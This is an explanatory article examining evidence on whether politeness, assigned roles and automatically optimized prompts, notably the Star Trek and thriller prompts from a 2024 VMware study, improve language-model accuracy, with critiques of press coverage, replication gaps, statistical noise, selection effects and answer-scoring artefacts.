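In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish on eight qualities such as clarity, depth and conciseness. Polite prompts improved the average score by up to 11%. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. This result is compatible with the near-zero effects on exam questions, because a reply can gain depth and readability without becoming more correct.

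### Telling the model who it is

The case for roles began with striking results for GPT-3.5 in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023). Its method puts a two-turn conversation before every question. The user tells the model that it is now "an excellent math teacher" whose lessons are always correct, and that the user is one of its students. The model accepts the role in a few enthusiastic sentences. The researchers sampled several of these replies and used the one that best captured the role. They chose different roles for other tasks, including that of the coin in a puzzle about coin flips.

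They tested twelve sets of questions with greedy decoding. The table gives six of them, and its last column shows whether GPT-3.5 already wrote out its working when given only the question.

| Task | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Role | Working without a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% | no |
| Following coin flips | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% | no |
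| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% | no |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% | yes |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% | yes |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% | yes |

The role raised accuracy by an average of 41 points in the three tasks where the model did not already write out its working, and by an average of three points in the other nine. These results fit well with the researchers' description of the role as an implicit trigger for chain of thought. Some of the role prompts also describe the procedure. In the task with swapped objects, the model's role is a recorder who will "fully record the whole process", which amounts to a request for written steps and so is not a minor change.

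The gains on AQuA-RAT and SVAMP need another explanation, because the model was already showing its working there and "step by step" added almost nothing. The teacher role may have made the model work more carefully. But on GSM8K, the role helped slightly less than simply asking for steps.

A much broader test found no such benefit. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The roles included 112 occupations, such as lawyer and software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother and friend. The prompts read "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer", and some variants began with "Imagine". The control prompt contained only the question.

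No role significantly improved accuracy over the control, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't. Assigning the role to the model's audience worked slightly better than assigning it to the model itself, which is odd if roles are meant to draw out expertise.

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rises considerably when each question is paired with its best role. A developer could use this only by picking the right role before seeing the answer, as with the best phrasing for each question. The researchers tried several automatic ways to pick roles, including a classifier they trained for this, but these often did no better than picking at random.

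Roles can change a model's answers without improving them on average. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, also tested 162 personas, on seven models and five sets of questions, and used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases for every model and every set of questions, so the content of a role has an effect beyond that of rewording. But some of the sets covered beliefs and values, where a different answer is neither better nor worse.

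*Principled Personas* (2025) reports more favourable results for expert roles, which often improved performance or left it unchanged, and only occasionally harmed it. Irrelevant details about the persona, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. Writing an elaborate character for an expert is therefore riskier than giving only a job title.

### A hard case: the poet

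When a model's score falls under a new role, the role may have changed the form of the reply rather than made the model worse at the task. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Their prompts told each model to think step by step, using its knowledge as an expert in some field, and in a side experiment the field was poetry. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions with five options each, GPT-4o mini scored 78.7% with its best ordinary role and 20.1% as a poet. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, fell from 55.5% to 3.9%.

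A program searched each reply for an answer in the expected form and counted the reply as wrong if it found none. A poet who solves Aku's problem might end with a line about fifteen cookies on every plate. The reasoning is right, but there is no numeral for such a program to find. Write r for the share of replies in which the program finds an answer, and a for the accuracy among those replies. Then:

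score = r × a

Suppose a model normally gives a readable answer 98% of the time and 80% of those answers are right, for a score of 78.4%. If the poet role lowers the share of readable answers to 25% but 80% of them are still right, the score falls to 20%. The score is also 20% if the model in the poet role always gives a readable answer but guesses among five options. GPT-4o mini's score of 20.1% could come from either cause or a mixture of both.

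Gemma's 3.9% is more informative because pure guessing would give about 20%, so a loss of ability alone cannot easily explain it. If Gemma did at least as well as guessing whenever the program found an answer, then the program found one in fewer than a fifth of the replies. The prompt tells the model to solve algebra with a poet's knowledge, and a person who took that literally might well answer in verse. To find out how well Gemma could do algebra as a poet, a researcher would have to report r and a separately, or have people read the replies.

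The role had much less effect on factual questions. GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA fell only from 80.6% to 77.8% when it was given the role of a poet. Khan and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models struggle with irrelevant expertise, but that should have hurt the trivia answers too. A problem with the form of the reply would explain the uneven losses at least as well.

Tone can have the same kind of effect on length. In another part of their study, Yin and colleagues had models summarize 500 English news articles. The summaries became shorter as the prompts became less polite, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B wrote longer ones again when the prompt was extremely rude. Two standard measures of similarity to a reference summary hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at those would miss a difference that users would notice.

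Refusals may explain the worst politeness result. Yin and colleagues note that models may refuse to respond to highly disrespectful prompts. Suppose that Llama-2-70B refused 45% of the questions after the scumbag prompt and answered the rest as accurately as it did at the next level, where it scored 51.3%. Its score would be about 28%, close to the measured 28.4%. Refusals alone could therefore account for the drop from 51% to 28%, without any loss of knowledge, though this calculation doesn't show that they did.

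### Tasks where a role has helped

Assigning a role most clearly improved answers on tasks where an older model answered too quickly, without writing out its working, such as joining the last letters of words. Newer models usually write out their working anyway, so a role helps them less on these tasks.

Algebra is the best remaining candidate for a task where expert roles help. Khan and colleagues combined an expert role with the request to think step by step and tested 20 models, from GPT-4.1 down to ones with two billion parameters. On the algebra benchmark AQuA-RAT, 15 of the 20 scored higher with this combination than with either the bare question or the step-by-step request alone. GPT-4o rose from 71.7% with the step-by-step request alone to 80.3% when the role was added.

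These gains are probably too high. For each model, the researchers tried several roles in three positions in the prompt and reported the best combination, but they gave each ordinary prompt only one attempt. The largest gain was 44 points for Gemma-3-12B, which started at 23%, close to guessing. The same model solved 85% of GSM8K with the same plain request, so its starting score was probably low more because the scoring missed its answers than because it got the algebra wrong.

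The choice of role also mattered as much as having one. GPT-4.1 scored 80.3% on AQuA-RAT with no role and no request for steps. It scored 82.7% with a role the researchers selected by testing all eight on GPT-4o mini, and 68.5% with the role it had itself named as most suitable. Replacing the word "expert" with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 combinations of model and task, and deleting the word lowered it in 15. This suggests that "expert" helped, but any change to the best-scoring prompt is likely to lower the score.

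Giving models a role had mixed effects on their scores on OpenBookQA, a set of questions that require common knowledge and multi-step reasoning. GPT-4.1 improved from 87.2% with the plain request for steps to 94.4% with a role, while Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped from 64.6% to 40.0%. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests and caution against taking single-digit gains as proof of superiority. They also did not test models trained to reason before answering.

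Roles helped little on GSM8K. Some small models improved by up to four points over the better of the two ordinary prompts. For the five OpenAI models, the best role changed the score by between −1.2 and +0.8 points compared with the plain request for steps, a difference of at most 16 of the 1,319 problems.

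## The Star Trek and thriller prompts: what the experiment did and found

In February 2024, Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi, two machine learning engineers at the software company VMware, compared hand-written encouragements and roles like those described above with prompts that language models had composed by trial and error. Two of the models' prompts were fiction, one a starship scene in the style of Star Trek and the other like the opening of a political thriller. Both did well on the questions used to choose them, but slightly worse than an empty system message on a second set of questions. Most of the press coverage mentioned only the good scores.

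### Sixty hand-written messages

Battle and Gollapudi tested whether "positive thinking" in the system message improves a model's arithmetic. They used three open models from 2023: Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and Meta's Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

Each hand-written message had up to three parts. The first was a flattering description: "You are as smart as ChatGPT", "You are highly intelligent", "You are an expert mathematician" or "You are a professor of mathematics". The second was "Solve the following math problem" or "Answer the following math question". The third was "This will be fun!", "Take a deep breath and think carefully" or "I really need your help!" Any part could be missing, which gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations. The score for the combination with all three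 parts missing is the no-message baseline.

The same four solved problems followed the system message every time, and they gave only the final number, without any working. In one, Henry and three friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each, and the answer is 14. In half of the runs, the model had to reply with a number straight away. In the other half, the template supplied the words "Let's think step by step in order to", so the model wrote out its working first.

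The four question sets were the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 problems of the GSM8K test portion, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. The hand-written part of the study tested 60 messages with three models, two templates and these four sets, producing 1,440 scores.

When the models didn't write out their working, the wording of the message made little difference. On the ten-question set, Mistral-7B got exactly one problem right with each of the 60 messages. Llama-2-70B's score with each "positive" message either matched or fell below its score with no message. The models also did very poorly in this condition (Llama-2-13B scored 7%), so there were few right answers for a message to affect.

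When Llama-2-70B wrote out its working, the results depended on how many questions Battle and Gollapudi used. The positive messages averaged below the baseline on 10 and 25 questions and above it on 50 and 100. On the 100-question set, the model got 63 problems right with the empty message and between 62 and 70 with the other 59 messages, averaging about 66. Fifty-four of them beat the empty message. Those 54 comparisons all use the same baseline score, so the apparent small benefit of adding almost any message could come from that score happening to be two or three questions low.

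The messages did not combine predictably either. "You are as smart as ChatGPT" followed by "Take a deep breath and think carefully" produced 33 correct answers out of 50. With "Answer the following math question" between the two sentences, the score was 28, one of the lowest. Battle and Gollapudi found so many such exceptions that they wrote "the only real trend may be no trend" and turned to a program that searches for prompts automatically.

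### How a prompt optimizer works

A prompt optimizer needs a language model, a set of questions with known answers and a way to score replies. The program starts from a plain instruction and has the model propose several better ones, each with a system message and an answer prefix. It then puts each proposal into the template, has the model answer every question in the optimization set, and scores the proposal by the percentage of correct answers. In the next round, the program gives the model earlier proposals with their scores and has it write better ones. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the proposal with the highest score.

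The best-known prompt found by such a search is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google found it in 2023 with an optimizer called OPRO, described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. The phrase soon became general advice, and Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* presents it as a supportive prompt that improves a model's school mathematics. But its second half is an instruction to write out steps, so by the test used earlier the prompt changes the procedure as well as offering support.

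Battle and Gollapudi's shorter version, "Take a deep breath and think carefully", comes closer to testing the effect of the soothing words alone, because their template already included a request for steps. With this version as the whole system message, Llama-2-70B got as many problems right as it did with an empty message when tested on 25 and 50 questions, and one more when tested on 100.

Battle and Gollapudi ran their own search with DSPy, a programming library from Stanford that includes prompt optimizers. Each of the three models wrote its own prompts and always wrote out its working, and DSPy ran one search for each of the four set sizes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead*, which is based partly on an interview with Battle, the search took a couple of hours, compared with several days for the hand-written prompts.

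The method depends on the score. Battle told the magazine that developers should "just develop a scoring metric" and let the model do the rest. The programmer Willison, in *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead. Long live AI prompt engineering*, objected to the word "just" because deciding which of two prompts is better is still one of the hardest problems in the field. School mathematics avoids most of this difficulty because the answer to every problem is a single number.

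The score doesn't depend on whether a prompt makes sense. A proposed prompt about something other than mathematics is kept if the model gets more answers right with it. No one edits the prompts afterwards, and some of the winning ones still contain labels such as "Prefix #9" or "Instruction #X", apparently left over from the model's numbered list of proposals.

### The starship and the president's advisor

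Llama-2-70B wrote both fictional prompts. The Star Trek one was the best prompt found in the search with 50 questions. Its system message addresses "Command" and asks for help to "plot a course through this turbulence" and find the source of an anomaly, using all available data. The answer prefix begins "Captain's Log, Stardate", followed by an unfilled placeholder for the date. In the rest of the prefix, the crew have plotted their course and are approaching the anomaly, so the reply describes success before the model has done any arithmetic.

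Neither part mentions mathematics. The model could identify the kind of task only from the rest of the template, which described a grade-school problem and gave the four solved examples.

The thriller was the best prompt found in the search with 100 questions. In its system message, important people have hired the reader to solve "this math problem", and "The life of a president's advisor hangs in the balance." The reader must concentrate at all costs and use all of their mathematical genius, and then the sentence breaks off. This prompt does name the task, and it combines an invented scene with two kinds of addition discussed in the previous section, high stakes and praise for the model's ability.

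The thriller prompt's answer prefix starts with "With great urgency," but the version in the study's appendix continues for several more sentences. These include a "Basic Instruction" to explain a medical condition to a patient, and a "Proposed Instruction" that turns this into a scene at a community clinic with an elderly man and his worried family. Llama-2-70B apparently finished its proposal and then invented another example of the task the optimizer had given it, and the program kept the extra text. If so, the prompt's score was measured with the clinic text included.

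### The scores on two sets of questions

Battle and Gollapudi call the Star Trek prompt the highest-scoring one that Llama-2-70B produced for the 50-question set. They mean its score on the optimization set, the questions the program used to choose the prompt. They then tested the prompt on an equally large evaluation set that was not used in the search. The table gives both scores for the two fictional prompts, along with the scores of the best hand-written message at each size and of the empty message.

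| Llama-2-70B with written working | Optimization set | Evaluation set | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 questions** | | | |
| Star Trek prompt | 66% | 52% | 59% |
| Best hand-written message | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| No message | not reported | 60% | |
| **100 questions** | | | |
| Thriller prompt | 61% | 60% | 60.5% |
| Best hand-written message | 39% | 70% | 54.5% |
| No message | not reported | 63% | |

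On the 50 questions of the optimization set, the model answered 33 correctly with the Star Trek prompt and 22 with the best hand-written message. But on the evaluation set, it answered 26 correctly with the Star Trek prompt, 30 with the empty message, and 34 with the best hand-written message ("Solve the following math problem. I really need your help!"). Every hand-written message did better than the Star Trek prompt on this set, most of them by at least four problems.

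With the thriller prompt, the model also did worse than with the empty message, getting 60 of the 100 evaluation questions right instead of 63. All 59 hand-written messages did better than the thriller, and the best was "You are a professor of mathematics. Solve the following math problem." Neither fictional prompt beat the empty message on questions that weren't used to choose the prompts. The gaps, four problems in 50 for Star Trek and three in 100 for the thriller, are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that fiction hurts accuracy.

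Battle and Gollapudi still concluded that the automatic prompts "perform better and generalize better" than the hand-written ones. They judged each prompt by its average score over the two sets, which should be high, and the difference between its two scores, which they call the delta and which should be low. The fictional prompts do better on both measures at both sizes. The Star Trek prompt's average is 3 points higher than that of its hand-written counterpart, and its delta is 14 compared with 24. The thriller prompt's average is 6 points higher, and its delta is 1 compared with 31.

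The average partly hides how the two kinds of prompt were chosen. The optimizer picked the fictional prompts because they did best on the optimization set, while the best hand-written messages were included because they did best on the evaluation set. Each prompt therefore has one score from the questions used to choose it and one from questions that were not, and each does better on the questions used to choose it. A fairer test would have used a third set that played no part in either choice.

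A low delta is also a good sign only if the two sets are equally hard, which these figures make doubtful. With the professor message, the model got 70 of the evaluation questions right but only 39 of the optimization questions. That was the highest evaluation score of the 60 messages, so luck probably raised it a little. But the average evaluation score for the whole group was about 66, so luck explains only a few points of the 31-point gap. Either the optimization questions were much harder, or something differed in how the program ran or scored the two sets.

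If the problems in the other set were harder, a prompt that worked equally well everywhere should have scored far higher on the evaluation set, as the professor message did. The thriller scored about the same on both sets, with a delta of 1. It was 22 problems ahead of the professor message on the other set but 10 behind on the evaluation set, a reversal that the delta doesn't show.

The 22-point gap on the optimization sets, which is the same at both model sizes, is the best evidence in the prompts' favour. It is hard to interpret because nobody has published a score for the empty message on those questions. If Llama-2-70B solved about 44% of them without a message, the Star Trek prompt was a large improvement. If it solved about 66%, the prompt added nothing and the hand-written message did harm. The first is more likely because the hand-written message scored low.

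Even if the gain is real, the story may not have caused it. The optimizer changed both the system message and the answer prefix (the opening words of the reply), while the hand-written messages kept the template's standard prefix. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a gain came from the request to Command, the captain's log, or simply a different opening to the reply.

### The other ten winners

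Battle and Gollapudi printed the winner of every search, twelve in all. The table summarizes the system messages.

| Model | Questions | What the winning system message asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 | One arithmetic operation on two numbers, if both are positive integers |
| Mistral-7B | 25 | A detailed description of the problem and of each step |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | More detailed and accurate descriptions of events, actions and problems |
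| Mistral-7B | 100 | The word "even" if the sum of x and y is even, otherwise "odd" |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 | A clever and creative solution of 2x + 3 = 7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 25 | A clever way to present a mathematics question (the sentence is garbled) |
| Llama-2-13B | 50 | An explanation of each step, including any loopholes |
| Llama-2-13B | 100 | The solution of 2x + 3 = 7 by any method |
| Llama-2-70B | 10 | The square root of the sum of the squares of a point's three coordinates |
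| Llama-2-70B | 25 | A vivid picture of the problem in the mind's eye |
| Llama-2-70B | 50 | The course through the turbulence (Star Trek) |
| Llama-2-70B | 100 | The rescue of the president's advisor (thriller) |

Only the last two are fiction. Four others ask for descriptions, steps or mental pictures, which is sensible but wordy advice for a word problem. Five set a different mathematical task from the one the model had to do. The longest of these, from Llama-2-13B, includes a wrong solution to its own equation, giving x = 4 instead of 2.

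The rule about even and odd numbers is at least as strange as the starship. Every answer in GSM8K is a number, so a model that followed the rule would fail the whole test. Battle and Gollapudi report that Mistral-7B struggled to write prompts for itself with fewer questions but succeeded with 100, when it produced this rule. Averaged over both sets, the prompt did at least as well as the best hand-written message, and Mistral-7B's best average with 100 questions was 41%. The model must have worked out its task from the solved examples and largely ignored the instruction.

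This makes the Star Trek prompt less of a special case. Llama-2-13B's best average with 100 questions was 43%, achieved with a prompt that told it to solve one fixed equation unrelated to the problems. Any explanation of why a captain's log would help with arithmetic applies to only one of the twelve winning prompts.

The results also differ from the companies' own. Mistral AI had reported 52% for Mistral-7B on the whole GSM8K test portion, and Meta had reported 29% for Llama-2-13B and 57% for Llama-2-70B. Battle and Gollapudi used about 15% of the test questions, and their best averages for the same models were 41%, 43% and 61%, the last with the thriller prompt. Neither company had published its prompts, so the two engineers could only guess at the reasons for the gaps, and they called on researchers to print every prompt they use. Their scores were 11 points lower for Mistral-7B and 14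 points higher for Llama-2-13B, gaps about as large as the differences between prompts that they had set out to explain.

### How the press told it

New Scientist reported the study first, and other outlets picked up its story. *AI chatbots can apparently get better at math for the strangest reason* (Germain, 2024), which ran in Gizmodo and Quartz, said that chatbots do better at math when users tell them to pretend they are on Star Trek. Windows Central made nearly the same claim. In *Are AI chatbots better at math*, Government Technology asked whether pretending to be Star Trek characters helps and answered, "It appears so."

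These summaries present one result as a general rule. The prompt came from one of three models, at one of four set sizes, and the study reports no test of it on the other two models. Llama-2-70B wrote the scene itself during the search, and the program put the captain's log at the start of the reply for the model to continue, so no one told a chatbot to pretend. Most importantly, the prompt was "better" only than the hand-written messages, and only on the optimization set. On the evaluation set it scored below the empty message, which none of these reports mentions.

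The study's wording encouraged this reading. Battle and Gollapudi wrote that the model's mathematical reasoning could apparently be "enhanced by the expression of an affinity for Star Trek", and most of the articles quote or paraphrase that sentence. They are more cautious in the abstract, where they state that results do not generalize across models.

Some of the coverage was more careful. ScienceAlert, in an article first published by Business Insider, described the improvement as dramatic but limited it to "one instance", and warned readers that the research was no reason to talk to a chatbot like a Starfleet commander. It also quoted Catherine Flick of Staffordshire University, who said "the model is not a Trekkie". IEEE Spectrum joked that the model did better because it thought it was Captain Kirk, but printed the rule about even and odd numbers alongside the Star Trek prompt, so readers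 could see that the winning prompts had no common theme.

Asked why the models produced such odd prompts, Battle called it "the $64 million question", according to a report carried by Government Technology. He also told New Scientist that nobody should ever write a prompt by hand again. The two searches that produced fictional prompts don't support advice that strong, because in both, a plain hand-written sentence scored higher on the evaluation set than the prompt the optimizer chose.

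Germain, by then at the BBC, returned to the story in a February 2026 column, which BusinessGhana reprinted as *Do you have to be polite to AI*. The column repeats that a model "got better at basic maths" when researchers made it pretend to be on Star Trek, but argues that such tricks are now a waste of time.

### No replication, and little room for one on GSM8K

There is no known replication of either prompt, on the original models or on newer ones such as GPT-4o and the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

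The nearest thing to an update is Battle's opinion in the 2026 column, where he describes the effects of wording on the older models as "100% a crapshoot". He and others interviewed for it think that current models are better at picking out the important parts of a prompt, and that small changes in language probably won't sway them in any consistent way that users could exploit. This is a reasonable view from someone who works with these systems, but the column cites no test of it.

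A new trial on GSM8K would also have little improvement left to measure. In *chain-of-thought in large language models*, a small replication of chain-of-thought experiments, bythyag found that versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93% to 96% on GSM8K and on a set of common-sense questions, whether or not the prompt asked them to show their working. Even a perfect prompt could add only four to seven points, or roughly 50 to 90 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and some of the remaining errors may lie in the questions or the scoring.

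Replications of related techniques give little reason to expect a large effect. In a blog post, Anand tested emotional, flattering, threatening and expert wordings on 40 models, using multiplication problems with numbers of up to seven digits. None helped materially, and some lowered accuracy slightly. Only "Think step by step" seemed to help, raising accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, but the gain was not quite statistically significant. Multiplication leaves more room for improvement than GSM8K does, so the lack of gains is less likely to be due to models already scoring near the maximum. However, Anand did not test a wording with an invented scene.

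Hagendorff (2024) warns that research on the behaviour of language models in general could face a replication crisis, because the field is new and lacks clear methodological rules. The warning rests on repeat tests of several well-known prompting techniques, including chain of thought and emotional prompts, with models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

Repeating the original experiment would not be difficult. Anyone can download Llama-2-70B, the paper includes the templates and both prompts, and more than 1,100 of the GSM8K test problems were not used. A researcher could run the empty message, the professor message and the starship prompt on all of them, with and without the captain's log at the start of the reply. That would supply the missing baseline and show whether the scene or the prefix had any effect.

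## Chance, selection and scoring: how much of an effect is real

Before asking why a captain's log would help a model with arithmetic, it is worth checking that it did. A sceptic can argue from four premises that a reported wording effect is an artefact:

1. A score on a few dozen questions varies by chance, often by as much as the reported effect.
2. A researcher who tries many prompts and reports the best one tends to report a lucky one.
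3. Scoring programs reject some correct answers, and the wording of the prompt affects how many.
4. Models can answer an identical prompt differently on different runs, so two prompts would get somewhat different scores even if wording had no effect.

All four things happen, but the sceptic's conclusion follows only if they are large enough to produce the effect in question, which depends on the experiment. The Star Trek study is a good one to check because Battle and Gollapudi printed the score of every message they wrote by hand in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024).

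### Twenty-six right against thirty

The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy a on n questions it is:

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

At 60% accuracy on 50 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or about 7 points. If a model using a given prompt solves 60% of such problems in the long run, its score on 50 questions will fall outside 53% to 67% about a third of the time. The standard error drops to 4.9 points with 100 questions and 1.3 points with the full GSM8K test set. Su and colleagues cite a warning by Bowyer and colleagues (2025) that the usual formulas can give misleading error bars when a benchmark has only a few hundred questions.

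On the 50 evaluation questions, Llama-2-70B got 26 right with the Star Trek prompt and 30 with the empty message, a difference of 8 percentage points. If each prompt had been tested on a different set of 50 questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 10 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

When both prompts are tested on the same questions, a researcher can compare them more precisely by going question by question. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, and this shared luck cancels out in the comparison. McNemar's test uses only the questions that the model answered correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other. If the wording makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either prompt. The p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

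The published totals show only that the empty message won four more of these questions than the Star Trek prompt did. Several splits would fit:

| Right only with Star Trek | Right only with the empty message | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.54 |

Even the most one-sided split has a p-value above the usual limit of 0.05, so the difference between 26 and 30 is not statistically significant, however the individual answers fell. At least six questions would have to differ, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The thriller prompt's 60 against 63 is even weaker evidence, with a p-value of at least 0.25.

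For larger gaps, the result of a paired test depends on how many questions the model got right under only one prompt and how many under only the other. Counting these requires a record of whether each answer was right under each prompt. Battle and Gollapudi report only totals, as do most studies of prompt wording.

### The best of sixty

With 50 questions and written working, the 60 hand-written messages gave Llama-2-70B a mean score of 61.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The best was "Solve the following math problem. I really need your help!", with 68%. Nobody needs a theory about pleading to explain why it came first. The highest of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean:

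61.9 + 2.3 × 2.6 ≈ 68

Because of this selection effect, the top message's rank alone is no evidence that it is special. Some message had to come first, and its score was about what we would expect for the highest of any 60 such numbers.

The calculation takes the standard deviation of 2.6 points as given and would fit equally well if that spread came entirely from real differences between the messages, so it does not show that they are all equally good. Separating real differences from chance requires testing the same messages on new questions.

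Battle and Gollapudi's 100-question set contains their 50-question set, so subtracting one total from the other gives each message's score on the second 50 questions. The winning message got 34 of those right, slightly below the average of 35.2. Across all 60 messages, the correlation between the scores on the two halves was 0.04, so a message's score on the first half was almost useless for predicting its score on the second.

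Even patterns that look too regular to be luck can disappear on new questions. On the first 50 questions, the 15 messages ending in "I really need your help!" averaged 32.0 right answers, and the 15 ending in "This will be fun!" averaged 30.0. On the next 50, the averages were 35.1 and 35.3. Fifteen messages per group is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same questions and a few borderline questions can shift a whole group's scores together.

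Two other patterns held up in both halves. The 20 messages containing "Solve the following math problem" averaged about one more right answer per half than the 20 without a task description. Mistral-7B did worse with the empty message than with the average message, getting 16 right against 19.5 on the first half and 19 against 20.9 on the second. Its score of 35% with the empty message on the full 100 questions was nearly three standard deviations below the mean. Having some system message may well have helped that model a little, though the choice among the other 59 mattered less.

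### Can selection produce a 22-point lead?

The sceptic still has to explain the gap on the optimization set, where Llama-2-70B got 33 of 50 right with the Star Trek prompt and 22 with the best hand-written message. We need to estimate how much selection inflated the 33.

If the program's candidates had varied as little as the 60 hand-written messages, a lead of 22 points would be more than eight standard deviations, too large for any search to produce by luck. The candidates probably varied more, since the program also rewrote the opening of the reply. The assumption most favorable to luck is that every candidate had a 44% chance of success on each question, independently of the others. The standard deviation would then be 7 points, and the lead would be just over three standard deviations. A search would need about 700 candidates for its best one to be expected to lead by that much through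 luck.

That would have required about 35,000 worked answers. Battle and Gollapudi needed about 11,000 to test their 60 messages with written working on all four sets. This took days with the 70-billion-parameter model, while the automatic search took a couple of hours. Luck among equally good prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

A prompt can also be better on a particular set of questions without being better in general. For example, a certain opening might help the model avoid a mistake it would otherwise make on several of the 50 problems. The program would then be more likely to select that opening, even though it gives no advantage on other problems. The Star Trek prompt's fall from 66% to 52% on new questions is consistent with this explanation.

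The hand-written score may also be too low. In all twelve combinations of model and set size, the best hand-written message did worse on the optimization set than on the evaluation set. With 100 questions, the gaps were 20, 22 and 31 points, and the selection effect accounts for only about 4 points of each. Harder questions in the optimization set could explain the rest. But if the program ran or scored the two sets differently, and that caused the gap, part of the Star Trek prompt's 22-point lead would not be due to the prompt.

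A reader cannot tell how much of the effect is real without the number of candidates and their scores, the no-message baseline on the optimization set, and the individual answers. Depending on how the answers overlap, a paired test of 33 against 22 gives a p-value anywhere from 0.001 to 0.14, before correcting for selection.

### Correct answers that score zero

*Flaw or Artifact?* makes the fullest case that faulty scoring produces much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity. It covers seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six tests with 12 prompt templates each. The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The first used the usual fixed rules, which compare the probabilities of the permitted options or match the text of the reply. These rules can be crude, giving "fifty years" only half credit if the reference is "50 years". In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash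 read each reply next to the reference and decided whether they matched.

Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the most striking result, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. Under the fixed rule, its accuracy ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) In one template, the instruction is to reply "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. Gemma is then unlikely to start its reply with the letter, so a rule that compares the probabilities of letters as the first word could easily pick out the wrong choice.

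The models' ranking also became steadier. The next table gives the average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. Each row compares the same four models under both methods, except the last row, which compares all seven.

| Test | Fixed rule | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
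| OpenBookQA (common knowledge) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference in the MATH row because that test's fixed rule already recognizes equivalent expressions, so a sound rule can remove the artefact as well as a judge does. The argument holds only partly for GPQA, where a correlation of 0.50 leaves plenty of disagreement about which model is better.

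For each test, three students also judged 600 answers from one model, which answered 50 questions under all 12 templates. For GPT-4.1 mini on MATH, their verdict was the same under every template for 68% of the questions. The researchers take this as a sign that templates hardly matter, but for the other 32%, at least one template led to a different verdict. These differences cannot all be attributed to wording, because the solved examples changed along with the MATH templates and the study never ran the same prompt twice.

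Several of the NarrativeQA templates use fictional framing. One opens with a story fragment retrieved from the "Galactic Chronicles", another with a "gritty tale from the backstreets of the city", and a third imitates a military briefing. The same set of 12 also includes a plain "Read the excerpt. Answer the question. Keep it short." When a model judged the answers, the scores of all the models tested varied little across the 12 templates. This is the closest thing to a test of science-fiction framing on models newer than Llama 2, though the task was reading comprehension and involved no arithmetic.

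An appendix covers two older models, Llama-2-7B and the version of Mistral-7B that Battle and Gollapudi used. When the judge replaced the fixed rule, the standard deviation across paraphrases fell from 3.9 points to 1.0 for Mistral-7B and from 14.1 to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B. Mean accuracy for Llama-2-7B rose from 37% to 56%, which means the fixed rule had marked only about two-thirds as many of its answers correct as the judge did.

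A loss of that size could account for the entire 22-point lead in the Star Trek study, because 22 right answers are also two-thirds of 33. This would happen if the model solved 33 problems with each prompt but the program failed to read a third of the correct replies after the hand-written message. Battle and Gollapudi added four solved examples because the models would not otherwise reply in a usable form, and they wrote a step to handle differences such as "30000" and "30,000". They do not say how many replies remained unreadable. However, the same hand-written message scored 68% on the evaluation set, so for unreadable replies to explain the lead, the program would have had to miss a third of the correct answers on one set and few on the other.

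### Who checks the judge?

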